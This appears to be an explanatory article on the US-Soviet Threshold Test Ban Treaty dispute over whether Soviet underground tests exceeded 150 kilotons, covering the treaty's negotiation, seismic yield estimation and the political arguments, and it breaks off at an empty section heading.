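# Did the Soviet Union break the 150-kiloton limit? The Threshold Test Ban Treaty compliance dispute

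## The 150-kiloton limit and how a distant explosion is measured

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) between the United States and the Soviet Union limits underground nuclear weapons tests to a yield of 150 kilotons (kt). President Richard Nixon and General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 3 July 1974, but it did not enter into force until 11 December 1990. In the years between, both governments said they were keeping to the limit, but during the 1980s the US government told Congress that several Soviet tests had probably exceeded it. Many seismologists disagreed, arguing that the American estimates were too high because seismic waves lose less strength beneath the Soviet test site than beneath the American one.

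Yield is the energy that a nuclear explosion releases. A kiloton originally meant the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, but experimental values for TNT differ and there are several kinds of ton, so American scientists defined the kiloton as 10^12 calories during the Manhattan Project. Soviet scientists adopted the same definition. Yield is still slightly ambiguous, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. Only energy released promptly counts towards the yield, but "promptly" has no agreed meaning, and neutrons from the device release further energy in the surrounding ground. The two countries might therefore have assigned slightly different yields to the same explosion. The treaty's 150-kt limit still allowed tests more than ten times as large as the Hiroshima bomb, which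 had a yield of about 13 kt.

A 1963 treaty had already banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, leaving only underground testing. Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), the TTBT's formal name, forbids any underground weapon test above 150 kt from 31 March 1976 onwards. It also commits each side to hold as few tests as possible and to keep negotiating towards a complete ban. Under Article II, each country checks the other's compliance by its "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a country's own monitoring equipment, and promises not to interfere with the other's. The 1974 text gave neither side a right to place instruments or inspectors at the other's test site, so the United States had to judge Soviet yields from seismic stations outside the Soviet Union.

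The almost two years between signature and starting date left time to negotiate a companion treaty on nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals. They also left time for large tests. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the American warheads and bombs tested in this interval had yields two to seven times the coming limit.

Peaceful explosions complicated the negotiations because a device that moves earth is not essentially different from a weapon. A State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* records Secretary of State Henry Kissinger warning the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the United States could not in practice ratify a threshold treaty without some assurance about peaceful explosions. Gromyko objected that this would leave his country without the right to carry them out. The negotiators settled the matter by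 leaving peaceful explosions out of the TTBT (Article III) and regulating them in the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 28 May 1976, which applies the same 150 kt limit to each individual explosion.

### How the number came to be 150

Early American plans defined the limit by seismic magnitude rather than in kilotons. Lodal and Sonnefeldt described this as the standard version of the ban in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, written for Kissinger before a visit to Moscow. In June 1974 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission still favoured this form, and their joint position paper (DoD and AEC, 1974) suggested a threshold of magnitude 5.8 and an annual quota of five tests.

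A limit on seismic magnitude has the advantage of restricting the quantity that foreign stations measure, so nobody has to argue about converting it to yield. But explosions of equal magnitude at two different sites can have different yields, and the country whose rock transmits waves more efficiently would have had to test smaller weapons. A limit in kilotons is formally equal for both countries, but checking it requires converting magnitude into yield, and most of the later dispute concerned that conversion.

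The Soviet ministries responsible for weapons wanted a sliding scale. A member of the Soviet delegation later recalled, without vouching for the exact figures, a proposal that began with one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kt) and three or four of 500 kt. The American negotiators would not discuss numbers, and such an elaborate scheme would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow was ready to accept. The delegations left their leaders to decide the limit.

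There are two opposing accounts of what followed. In van der Vink and Paine's account, which draws on American sources, the US figure rose. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kt, and Nixon proposed 100 kt once he was in Moscow. Before the Soviet side had answered, Kissinger raised the offer because he had learned overnight that Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150 kt.

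William Hyland, who had been at the summit as head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, gave the Soviet delegate a different account at a US Embassy reception in March 1984, one in which the proposed limit fell. According to Hyland, the American military wanted 600 kt, but Kissinger thought this far too high, and he and Gromyko then agreed on 200 kt. Kissinger had second thoughts and prompted Nixon to hold out for 150 kt. Brezhnev went to another room with Alexei Kosygin and Nikolai Podgorny, then came back and accepted. Gromyko kept arguing for 200 kt, which the Americans had already conceded, until Kosygin told him to sit down.

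The State Department's contemporary *Memorandum of Conversation* of a meeting between the two leaders in the Kremlin supports parts of this. Kissinger reported that the US side had proposed 150 kt and a single threshold at a meeting that morning. Brezhnev mentioned a brief exchange among the Soviet leaders just beforehand and then accepted the figure, calling it "a big concession on our part". The record doesn't mention 75, 100 or 200 kt, and Gromyko's only contribution on the number was the word "kilotons". The delegate remembered a treaty text that was complete except for the number, but in the record Kissinger listed open questions about peaceful explosions, geological data and a review clause, and doubted whether the two sides could finish an agreement during the visit.

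We can safely conclude that the United States proposed 150 kt and that Brezhnev would have accepted a higher limit. How that figure was reached is less certain. Hyland's account is second-hand and dates from ten years later, but it need not contradict the other one, since the arms control agency and the military may well have started from opposite ends of the range. Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification had little to do with the choice, because foreign seismic stations could readily monitor any of the three levels from 75 to 150 kt. They think 150 kt was most likely chosen because it disrupted the US weapons programme least while ending a Soviet advantage at high yields. The Soviet Union had an isolated Arctic test site, Novaya Zemlya, whereas large explosions in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas and the alternative American site in Alaska was politically awkward.

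### Observed but not ratified

President Gerald Ford sent both treaties to the Senate on 29 July 1976. A week later US officials gave the Soviet ambassador a note, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram 196181 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, in which they acknowledged that they could not predict how long ratification would take, and it ultimately took fourteen years. President Jimmy Carter preferred a complete test ban and withdrew the treaties. President Ronald Reagan resubmitted them in January 1987, but the Senate again did not complete the process. Several senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough.

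Both countries were nonetheless under an obligation, which the Office of Technology Assessment located in Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to ratify, and neither government had done so. Article IV of the test ban treaty ties entry into force to the exchange of ratifications, so Van der Vink and Paine cannot be right that the treaty "technically entered into force" on signature. The distinction between this obligation and a treaty in force matters somewhat, because a series of 300 kt tests would plainly have defeated the purpose of a 150 kt limit, but it is much less clear that a single 160 kt test would have.

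Weapon designers cannot predict an explosion's yield exactly, so a device meant to stay below 150 kt may somewhat exceed it. The two governments therefore reached a separate understanding, which accompanied the treaties to the Senate in 1976, that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about them. American officials came to call this the "whoops" clause.

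The understanding gives no figure for "slight". It applies to the true yield of an explosion and makes no allowance for errors by the country measuring it. An estimate of 170 kt might reflect a legal test measured too high, a tolerated accident, or a deliberate breach. Seismology can help assess the first possibility, but it cannot show whether an excess was intended.

The lack of ratification did most harm to the measurements. Under a protocol to the treaty, the two countries were to exchange information they had until then kept secret: the boundaries and geology of the test sites, and the yield, time, depth and position of two past explosions in each geologically distinct testing area. These explosions were to have yields as near 150 kt as possible and never below 15 kt. They were meant for calibration, which means fixing the relation between magnitude and yield at a site by recording explosions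 whose yields are independently known. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) describes the treaty as the first agreement by the two countries to share data from their testing programmes.

But the exchange was not due until ratification, and it did not take place until June 1988. American critics of the treaty opposed ratification because the measurements were too uncertain, even though ratification would have required the exchange of data that could make them less uncertain. The data might have reduced the uncertainty less than hoped, since the original protocol gave neither side any way to confirm the yields that the other reported. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that many experts doubted the value of figures they could not check.

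### From ground motion to magnitude

An underground nuclear explosion releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second. It vaporises the rock around it and sends out a shock wave that crushes rock further away. The shock wave weakens as it spreads, until the rock it squeezes springs back. Beyond that point it travels as seismic waves, much like those from an earthquake. Three kinds of seismic wave matter for estimating yields.

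P waves are compressional waves, like sound. They travel through the Earth, passing deep into the mantle on their way to a distant station, and arrive before any other seismic waves. An explosion produces P waves efficiently because it pushes outwards almost equally in all directions, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect them even from small explosions. In 1974 American analysts estimated Soviet yields from P waves alone.

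Rayleigh waves travel along the surface, somewhat like ripples on a lake, and their motion weakens with depth. Those used to estimate yield take about 20 seconds per cycle. They travel at about 3 km per second, so their wavelength is about 60 km, and small irregularities in the Earth affect them much less than they affect P waves.

Lg waves are shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side, trapped in the continental crust. They strike the bottom of the crust at such a shallow angle that they reflect completely, as light does inside a binocular prism. They can travel thousands of kilometres across a continent, but they die out quickly under an ocean, where the crust is thin. Rayleigh and Lg waves from small explosions are weak, and distant stations may not detect them at all below about 50 kt.

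To obtain a magnitude from a P wave, a seismologist measures the largest swing of the trace, from peak to trough, within its first few seconds. Dividing by the magnification of the instrument gives the amplitude of the ground motion, *a*, in nanometres. The body-wave magnitude, mb, is then

mb = log(*a*/*T*) + *C*

where *T* is the duration of one cycle in seconds, usually between 0.5 and 1.5, and *C* compensates for the distance the wave has travelled. The logarithm is to base 10, so a tenfold increase in amplitude at the same period adds one unit. The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, has the same form but uses Rayleigh waves with a period near 20 seconds and its own distance correction. For Lg waves the analyst extrapolates the measured amplitude back to a point 10 km from the explosion, allowing for the spreading and absorption of the wave along its path, and calculates a magnitude written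 mb(Lg). The published value of each magnitude is an average over several stations.

### From magnitude to yield

The Office of Technology Assessment gives the relation between magnitude and yield in this general form:

M = A + B log Y + bias correction

M is any of the three magnitudes, and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constants A and B depend on the type of magnitude, and analysts find them by plotting the magnitudes of explosions of known yield. To estimate an unknown yield, they solve the formula for Y by subtracting A and the bias correction from the measured magnitude, dividing by B, and taking the antilogarithm.

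The explosions whose yields US analysts knew were mainly American ones at the Nevada Test Site, along with French tests in the Sahara. The Soviet government had announced the yields of only a few of its tests. The official values of A and B were secret. The bias correction had to account for the difference in mb between equal explosions at two sites. When analysts set it too low for a Soviet test, they mistook part of the extra magnitude for a larger yield.

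One published formula conveys the scale of the problem. For explosions in water-saturated rock like that of Nevada, the Office of Technology Assessment gives

mb(Lg) = 3.943 + 1.124 log Y − 0.0829 (log Y)²

which has a small extra term beyond the general form. Put 75, 150 and 300 kt into it, and the magnitudes come out at 5.76, 6.00 and 6.22. Half the permitted yield and twice the permitted yield thus lie less than half a magnitude unit apart. If the measured magnitude of a 150 kt explosion is too high by a mere 0.1, the formula returns a little over 200 kt. An error that would hardly trouble a student of earthquakes is large enough here to suggest a broken treaty.

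### Error and uncertainty

There are two kinds of error in such estimates, which the Office of Technology Assessment explains with thermometers. Suppose people measure the day's temperature in a town with many thermometers, some in a park and others among buildings. The readings will differ a little because the instruments and places differ and observers do not all read a scale alike. This random error varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next. Most readings fall near the middle, and the average of many is better than any one of them.

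Now suppose that every thermometer has its zero in the wrong place. The readings scatter as before, but around the wrong temperature. This is systematic error. It shifts all the measurements the same way, so averaging cannot remove it. The remedy is to check the thermometers against a temperature known from another source.

Seismic yield estimates have both random and systematic errors. Local geology may focus waves on one station and scatter them away from another, and single-station values of mb for the same explosion typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4. Correcting for the known peculiarities of each station reduces this to between 0.1 and 0.15, and averaging over a well-spread network further reduces the effect of the scatter. A wrong bias correction raises or lowers every estimate for the site, however many stations contribute, so this systematic error has to be removed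 by calibration.

In practice, analysts who do not know the size of a systematic error often allow for it by widening the range they quote for random error. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the stated uncertainty in Soviet yield estimates included a large allowance of this kind, because the United States had never calibrated the Soviet site.

The usual way to state the result is a central value, the single best estimate of the yield, together with a factor of uncertainty. Multiplying and dividing the central value by this factor gives a range with a 95 percent chance of holding the true yield. For a central value of 150 kt:

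| Factor of uncertainty | 95 percent range | 50 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75–300 kt | 118–191 kt |
| 1.5 | 100–225 kt | 130–173 kt |
| 1.3 | 115–195 kt | 138–164 kt |

The uncertainty is expressed as a factor because magnitude depends on the logarithm of yield. Equal errors up and down in magnitude become equal ratios in yield, so the range extends further above the central value than below it. The last column shows that the true yield is often much closer to the estimate than the range in the column before it might suggest. Even with a factor of 2, there is an even chance that the true yield lies within about 40 kt of the estimate.

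The choice of 95 percent is a convention, and it changed during the dispute. When the two countries signed the treaty in 1974, American officials said seismic methods could measure yield to within a factor of 2, which they thought was good enough to verify the limit. They meant a range with a 90 percent chance of containing the true yield. The Office of Technology Assessment put the equivalent factor for a 95 percent chance at about 2.5, although its own table of ranges implies something closer to 2.3. By either figure, the "factor of 2" that officials quoted to the Senate in 1987 as a reason for doubt described a somewhat better measurement than the one officials had accepted in 1974.

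## What the United States charged, and when

The United States began complaining about Soviet yields within months of the limit taking effect on 31 March 1976. Apart from leaks to the press, the complaints stayed in diplomatic channels for six years. The Reagan administration then made them public, and from 1984 it reported them to Congress as a formal finding.

### Private protests, 1976 to 1980

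The Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), which runs the US network for monitoring nuclear tests, began reporting yields well above 150 kt as soon as the two countries started to observe the treaty, according to van der Vink and Paine. Two explosions in July 1976 led to a protest within weeks, although analysts still knew little about either. President Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, explained why in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*. The 4 July explosion was at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, apparently in hard rock. But if analysts had its location wrong by a kilometre or two, it had gone off in looser sediment, which transmits less of the blast, so the same signal would have meant a larger yield. The 29 July explosion was in salt, at least partly to create a storage cavity, and American knowledge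 of how salt transmits an explosion was "highly uncertain". Tapes from the more remote seismic stations also sometimes took sixty days to arrive.

On 5 August, without waiting for them, the government gave Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin its note about observing the limits until ratification. The note, as given in the State Department's *Telegram 196181 From the Department of State*, ends with a remark that, on preliminary data, the yield of both tests "may have exceeded 150 kt". Five days later a Soviet Foreign Ministry official, Roland Timerbayev, told an American diplomat over dinner that the Soviet embassy in Washington would soon issue a flat denial. He also hinted, according to the State Department's *Telegram 12672 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, that one of the two tests had been a peaceful explosion. Van der Vink and Paine mention only the Carter administration's protests, but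 the Ford administration made this one more than five months before Carter took office.

In 1977 AFTAC's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for the geological difference between the Nevada and Soviet sites. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, gave a more suspicious account in *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), writing that officials had looked for a scientific reason to doubt the estimates and that the Carter White House had then ordered the intelligence agencies to adopt a method that cut them in half. Both accounts agree that the estimates fell, but a panel trying to clear the Soviet Union would have had little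 reason to recommend only half the correction.

Within a year, however, the estimates were again well above the limit. Three large explosions in the summer of 1979 brought three more protests. Secretary of Energy James Schlesinger, who had insisted on 150 kt when he was Secretary of Defense, wrote to the White House that the latest explosion had very probably exceeded the limit. Marcum and Brement (1979), two members of the National Security Council staff, called this "technically correct" in *Memorandum From John Marcum and Marshall Brement of the National Security Council*, but added that other seismic data, which they did not fully understand, pointed to a considerably smaller yield. When American officials asked the Soviet diplomat Alexander Bessmertnykh whether his country still meant to keep to 150 kt, he insisted that it considered itself bound. He also tried to find out whether Washington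 was really worried about the explosion or about critics at home.

An explosion on 14 September 1980 came closest to changing what the United States did. Officials met at the White House ten days later and, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, found the yield uncertain enough to need further talks with British experts and a new review by an outside panel. The Soviet government had already refused technical consultations, so the officials agreed that Secretary of State Edmund Muskie should tell Gromyko that the matter, if unresolved, could severely damage the chances of ratifying the SALT II treaty on strategic arms. Muskie and Gromyko talked for three hours the next day but did not discuss the matter.

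The Department of Energy also wanted to drill a deep hole so that the United States could test above 150 kt by late October if it chose to. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the idea, while the State Department, the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) opposed it. Carter wrote in the margin that nobody was to do anything about such a test unless he was convinced "that we really need one" and that the country was ready to abandon the test ban agreement.

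Public estimates of the September explosion's yield soon appeared, and they differed by more than a factor of two. Representative Robin Beard and others put the yield between 320 and 640 kt, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments*. In January 1981 Lord Trefgarne, answering for the British government in Hansard (1981), said that the data did not allow a precise conclusion but that the yield was "probably about 150 kilotons".

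### The public charge and its changing wording

In May 1982 several senators urged Reagan to seek ratification, and the White House responded by disclosing its doubts about Soviet compliance. In July ACDA director Eugene Rostow told a Senate committee of "real concerns" about a number of Soviet tests. *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* records that Reagan went further in March 1983, telling a news conference that there was "every reason to believe there have been numerous violations".

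The first formal finding, which Reagan sent to Congress on 23 January 1984, was much weaker. In the text published by the Reagan Library (1984), the administration acknowledged that "the available evidence is ambiguous" and that it had been "unable to reach a definitive conclusion", but still judged that Soviet activities in a number of tests "constitute a likely violation of legal obligations under the TTBT". The administration did not give the yields, dates or number of these tests. The obligation in question was the duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty awaiting ratification.

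The test limit was one of seven issues in that report, and Reagan's covering message expressed different degrees of certainty about them. He wrote that the Soviet Union "is violating" the agreements on chemical and biological weapons, had "almost certainly" violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and had "probably" violated two provisions of SALT II. He used "likely" only for nuclear testing. He did not explain how "likely" differed from "probably", but he listed nuclear testing last, and the finding on it contained more admissions of doubt than most of the others.

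In his message of 1 February 1985, Reagan repeated his 1984 wording that the Soviet Union "is likely to have violated" the yield limit (Reagan Library (1985)). He hardened two of the other charges in the same message. The large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia went from an almost certain violation of the ABM Treaty to a definite one, and a new missile went from a "probable" violation of SALT II to a definite one. Another year of evidence had apparently not strengthened the charge about nuclear tests as much, and the report of December 1985 again called it "a likely violation".

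In 1986 the government reportedly changed its official method of estimating Soviet yields. The next report to Congress, in March 1987, did not acknowledge the change. In that report, *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1987) wrote only that the government had been reviewing its "methodologies for estimating Soviet nuclear test yields" and that the work was continuing. Although the charge depended on the method under review, he kept the December 1985 finding: "At present, with our existing knowledge of this complex topic, that finding stands". He expected the studies to provide only a "somewhat improved basis" for judging past Soviet compliance.

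In March 1987 the administration changed a word in its explanation of the "whoops" clause, which allowed for one or two slight breaches. In 1984 it had attributed the allowance to the difficulty of "predicting" a test's yield, which is a problem for the country that designs the weapon. The State Department had used the same word when it instructed its ambassador in Moscow about the understanding. The 1987 version said "estimating," a word that applies equally well to the difficulty a foreign observer faces. The two governments had not agreed to overlook errors of measurement, but a reader of the later version could easily suppose that they had.

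By December 1987 there was no finding. Reagan (1987), in *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives and the President*, promised to report on the treaty "at a later date", probably the following spring. He said that one Soviet test since testing resumed in February had concerned the United States enough to raise it with Moscow.

The United States repeated the charge in June 1988, apparently more strongly. Major General William Burns, by then director of ACDA, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the administration had again concluded there was a "likely violation", and that "the totality of evidence strengthens the previous findings". Asked for the reasoning, Burns replied that the aim was to verify "beyond reasonable doubt" that the Soviet Union was complying, and that the United States could not yet do so. He added, "That is why we say that it is likely" that the Soviets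 were violating the treaty.

Taken literally, this is a bad argument. The United States' inability to confirm that Soviet tests stayed below 150 kt did not mean that they had probably exceeded it. Van der Vink and Paine, who quote the exchange, conclude that Burns came close to treating uncertainty as evidence of noncompliance. Burns may have had classified material in mind when he spoke of the totality of evidence, but he mentioned none when the committee asked for his reasons.

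At the same hearing, administration witnesses called the Office of Technology Assessment's study of seismic verification "flawed". The committee asked them for technical evidence for the record, but they supplied none. The committee's chairman then took the unusual step of adding a foreword to the published transcript, in which he objected to "unsupportable and unsubstantiated charges".

President George Bush's administration changed the wording of the charge. His covering letter of 23 February 1990, published by the Bush Library (1990), welcomed several constructive Soviet steps on compliance. In the accompanying report, the administration no longer accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the test limit. Van der Vink and Paine note that it stated instead that "past evidence suggested" that a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the threshold. The new wording left open the possibility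 that the United States had misread the evidence, though it did not retract the charge.

### Soviet replies

Soviet officials denied exceeding the limit in 1976 and declared themselves bound by it in 1979, but they were less willing to discuss particular tests. In August 1979 the United States asked for technical data on that summer's three explosions, and by September 1980 it had also asked for consultations, which the Soviets refused. That refusal was hard to reconcile with the understanding on slight breaches, which provided for consultations on request. Moscow could answer that there had been no breach to discuss, but disclosing one yield with some supporting data would have done more to settle the dispute than repeated denials.

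American testing was open to a similar charge. US policy allowed tests with design yields up to 150 kt, which left the designers no margin for error. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Warnke)* asked the White House in 1977 to review this policy and, in the meantime, to postpone a decision on two proposed tests near the limit, code-named Reblochon and Scantling. The Office of Technology Assessment later found that the methods that put some Soviet tests above 150 kt also put about as many American tests above that limit.

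In September 1988 the Soviet news agency TASS ran a story headlined "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". Soviet scientists had gone to Nevada to watch the Americans measure one of their own explosions with CORRTEX, an on-site method that infers yield from the speed at which the underground shock wave crushes a buried cable. The Washington Post reported readings of about 155 to 163 kt. But the TASS correspondent wrote that the United States had kept to the limit, and that Soviet seismic stations had measured the explosion from a distance at 140 kt, as planned. He was criticizing the American preference for CORRTEX over distant seismic measurement.

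### Disagreement inside the US government

On 26 February 1987, the day the Soviet Union resumed testing after a moratorium of about nineteen months, the Senate Armed Services Committee received two very different assessments from within the US government. Robert Barker, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, who also led the American side in the talks on test limits, stressed that the factor-of-2 uncertainty in the yield estimates meant Soviet tests could have been at twice the legal limit. Milo Nordyke ran the treaty verification programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had been among the first to study the whole distribution of Soviet yield estimates statistically. He reported that the pattern was consistent with a country observing the 150 kt limit.

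Livermore's conclusion is hard to attribute to sympathy for a test ban. The laboratory designs nuclear weapons, and in 1983 two of its senior officials had publicly blamed the treaty's limits for an apparent plateau in weapon design, so they would have had reason to welcome proof of Soviet cheating.

A review panel of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had also examined the evidence and considered seismic data the most reliable basis for estimating Soviet yields. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, described the panel's view in a letter to Senator Claiborne Pell on 23 February 1987, which the Office of Technology Assessment cites. If the panel was right, the administration could not easily justify the charge by citing other intelligence that pointed to higher yields, and the dispute depended mainly on how analysts interpreted the seismic record.

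In written testimony, Barker also argued that the seismologists had "no empirical data, no hard data" for their estimates, only extrapolations from tests in quite different geology. The criticism had some merit, but the lack of calibration at the Soviet site weakened his own side's estimates just as much, because an estimate of 300 kt rested on the same kind of extrapolation as one of 150 kt.

### The case for the charge

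The Heritage Foundation's best argument compared Soviet tests at the same site with one another. This required no knowledge of Soviet geology, because waves from those explosions pass through the same rock. Analysts could make the comparison even if they could not measure any of the explosions exactly. Soviet tests after 1978 appeared about twice as large as those of the two years before, so either the later ones had reached some 300 kt or the earlier ones had stayed below 75 kt. The foundation found it hard to believe that the Soviet Union had tested at less than half the permitted yield for almost three years.

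It also pointed out that the United States had already lowered its estimates once, in 1977, and that 15 Soviet tests since 1978 still appeared substantially above the limit. Clearing the Soviet Union would therefore require assuming an uncertainty of nearly a factor of 4. This argument depends on the first correction having been adequate. The panel had knowingly chosen a low value, so part of the remaining excess came from the old error and did not require a second one to explain it.

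The highest figure in circulation has a similar weakness. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote that Soviet tests had appeared "to range as high as 400 kilotons", but he specified that this was by the criteria in use when the two countries made the agreement. Those criteria predate any correction for geology. If the 1977 change halved the estimates, as the Heritage Foundation says, Agnew's 400 kt becomes 200 kt. With an uncertainty of a factor of 2, the true yield could be anywhere from 100 to 400 kt, a range that includes the 150 kt limit.

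Barker argued that cheating would be worthwhile for the Soviet Union. Officials in 1974 had assumed that a test somewhat above 150 kt would be of little use to a country whose warheads were far larger. Barker testified that by 1987 most Soviet intercontinental missiles carried warheads of about 500 kt, so a test at 300 to 450 kt "can no longer be dismissed as having little military significance". Reagan told Congress in March 1987 that a country testing above the limit could develop advanced weapons with higher yields than its rival could.

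The accusers also relied on Soviet conduct under other treaties. Soviet underground tests had repeatedly released radioactive debris that crossed the country's borders, contrary to the 1963 treaty, and the Heritage Foundation thought that weak American protests had taught Moscow to expect no penalty. Their distrust had some basis. Bush's letter of 1990 records that the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had committed to correcting the violation at Krasnoyarsk, a radar in Siberia that the administration had been denouncing for years. A government that had broken one agreement was more likely to have broken another, but no one knows how much more likely, and the radar violation provides no information about the yield of an explosion in Kazakhstan.

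The foundation admitted that Soviet compliance was "technically plausible", meaning that nobody could disprove it scientifically, but thought it very unlikely considering everything else. The accusers therefore treated a judgement about Soviet intentions as the decisive evidence and the seismic estimates as support.

### The argument about motives

Jack Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, argued in *Lies that stopped a test ban* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1988) that the charge was known to be false when officials first made it. He wrote that American journals had published sound methods for estimating Soviet yields several years before the treaty, and that no analysis supporting the charge had ever survived scientific review. He left open whether Reagan, Secretary of State George Shultz and former Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger had misled the public deliberately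 or out of ignorance.

Officials may not have known that their figures were wrong, even though a correct method was available. The secret papers of 1976 to 1980, which were written for colleagues and not to persuade the public, contain no sign that they knew. Scowcroft listed reasons his estimates might change, Marcum and Brement admitted that they did not understand some of their data, and in September 1980 officials wanted outside experts to look at the problem again.

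Van der Vink and Paine make a more limited claim that is easier to defend. They argue that opponents of a complete test ban used doubts about verification to delay it, and could do so because the institutions that judged whether test limits were verifiable also opposed further limits. Both were involved in the dispute. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so his conclusions are not independent of the study's. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site.

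They do have evidence that officials wanted delay. Frank Gaffney, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, wrote in September 1988, soon after leaving the administration, that some officials regarded the limitations of CORRTEX as "virtues". The method needs advance access to the site of an explosion and is useless for detecting secret tests, so negotiating over it used up time that might have gone to a complete ban. Gaffney himself opposed such a ban, which makes him a credible witness to the tactic. White House officials told *Scientific American* much the same in private. The military's opposition predated Reagan's presidency. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing, Proliferation, Weapons* (1980) records that they advised against a complete ban in March 1977, partly because it might affect military capabilities.

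The administration's treatment of new data supports the same conclusion. In 1987 members of Congress proposed installing 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the proposal the same year Barker complained about the lack of hard data. In June 1988 the administration told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that comparing such stations with CORRTEX "would serve no practical purpose", and then complained again that the data were inadequate.

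Most of this evidence, however, concerns the choice of a monitoring method and the campaign against a complete ban. Gaffney and the anonymous officials did not say that anyone had invented or prolonged the accusation of cheating. The closest to direct testimony about the compliance reports comes from the other side of the argument. Pike and Rich (1984), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, said that Senate conservatives had demanded the January 1984 report as proof of Soviet deception and as a reason to shelve arms control. Reagan attributed the report to growing concern within his administration and a request that Congress had written into law. The two accounts are compatible, since conservative senators may well have been behind the request.

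The best evidence that the accusers were sincere is that they began complaining before the charge had any obvious use. Ford had just sent the treaties to the Senate when his officials protested in 1976, and Carter wanted to ban testing altogether. Neither president gained anything by finding Soviet violations, which could only make ratification harder, so hostility to test limits cannot explain where the charge came from. It better explains why the charge lasted until 1990, after AFTAC's own panel had conceded that a correction was needed and Livermore had found the record consistent with compliance.

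Someone could also oppose the limit and sincerely believe that the Soviet Union was breaking it. The Heritage Foundation argued openly that ratifying the treaty would harm American security even if Moscow accepted effective verification, because the United States needed to test larger weapons. Anyone who held that view had little reason to look for mistakes in a high estimate of a Soviet yield.

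## P-wave estimates and the geological difference between Nevada and Kazakhstan

At distant stations, an underground explosion in Kazakhstan produces P waves about twice as large as those of an equal explosion in Nevada. The disputed tests took place at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. Applying the Nevada-based American formula there unchanged would therefore give yields three or four times too high. To correct for this, analysts subtract the resulting difference in mb, known as the magnitude bias, before converting magnitude to yield. From 1977 onwards, US officials and their critics disagreed only about how much to subtract. The widest gap between their figures, about a quarter of a magnitude unit, was enough to double the estimated yield.

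### Why equal explosions produce unequal P waves

A P wave that reaches a station thousands of kilometres away leaves the explosion steeply downwards, crosses the crust and the top of the mantle, curves through the deep mantle and returns to the surface beneath the station. The deep part of the path is much the same for either site. The difference arises mainly in the uppermost 200 km or so, where rock temperature varies greatly from one region to another.

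Nevada lies in a region where the crust has stretched over unusually hot mantle. Hot rock does not spring back perfectly after a wave squeezes it, so each cycle turns a little of the wave's energy into heat and reduces its amplitude. Eastern Kazakhstan is geologically quiet and the mantle beneath it is colder, so P waves from Shagan River keep more of their amplitude.

Seismologists express the loss with a quantity called t* ("t-star"). It is the time a wave spends travelling divided by the quality factor Q of the rock, which is high where the rock absorbs little. A wave of frequency *f* arrives with its amplitude multiplied by

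e^(−π *f* t*)

If t* differs by Δt* between two paths, taking logarithms gives the difference in magnitude:

Δmb ≈ 1.36 *f* Δt*

Around 1980, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, collected the views of 31 scientists for *A Technical Assessment of Seismic Yield Estimation*. One contribution cites work by Zoltan Der, of the contractor Teledyne Geotech, who had found that t* varied by up to about 0.25 seconds between stations on old, stable continental rock and stations in the Basin and Range, the province that includes Nevada. The P waves used for mb complete roughly one cycle per second, and at that frequency a 0.25-second difference in t* changes the magnitude by 0.34 units, which is enough to produce a bias of the disputed size.

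The American formula also drew on French explosions in the Sahara, but these could not have exposed the problem because the mantle there is probably hot too, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The earliest formulas accounted for the rock around the explosion, but they assumed that all explosions in granite would follow a single line relating magnitude to yield, wherever they took place.

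### The warning from Alaska

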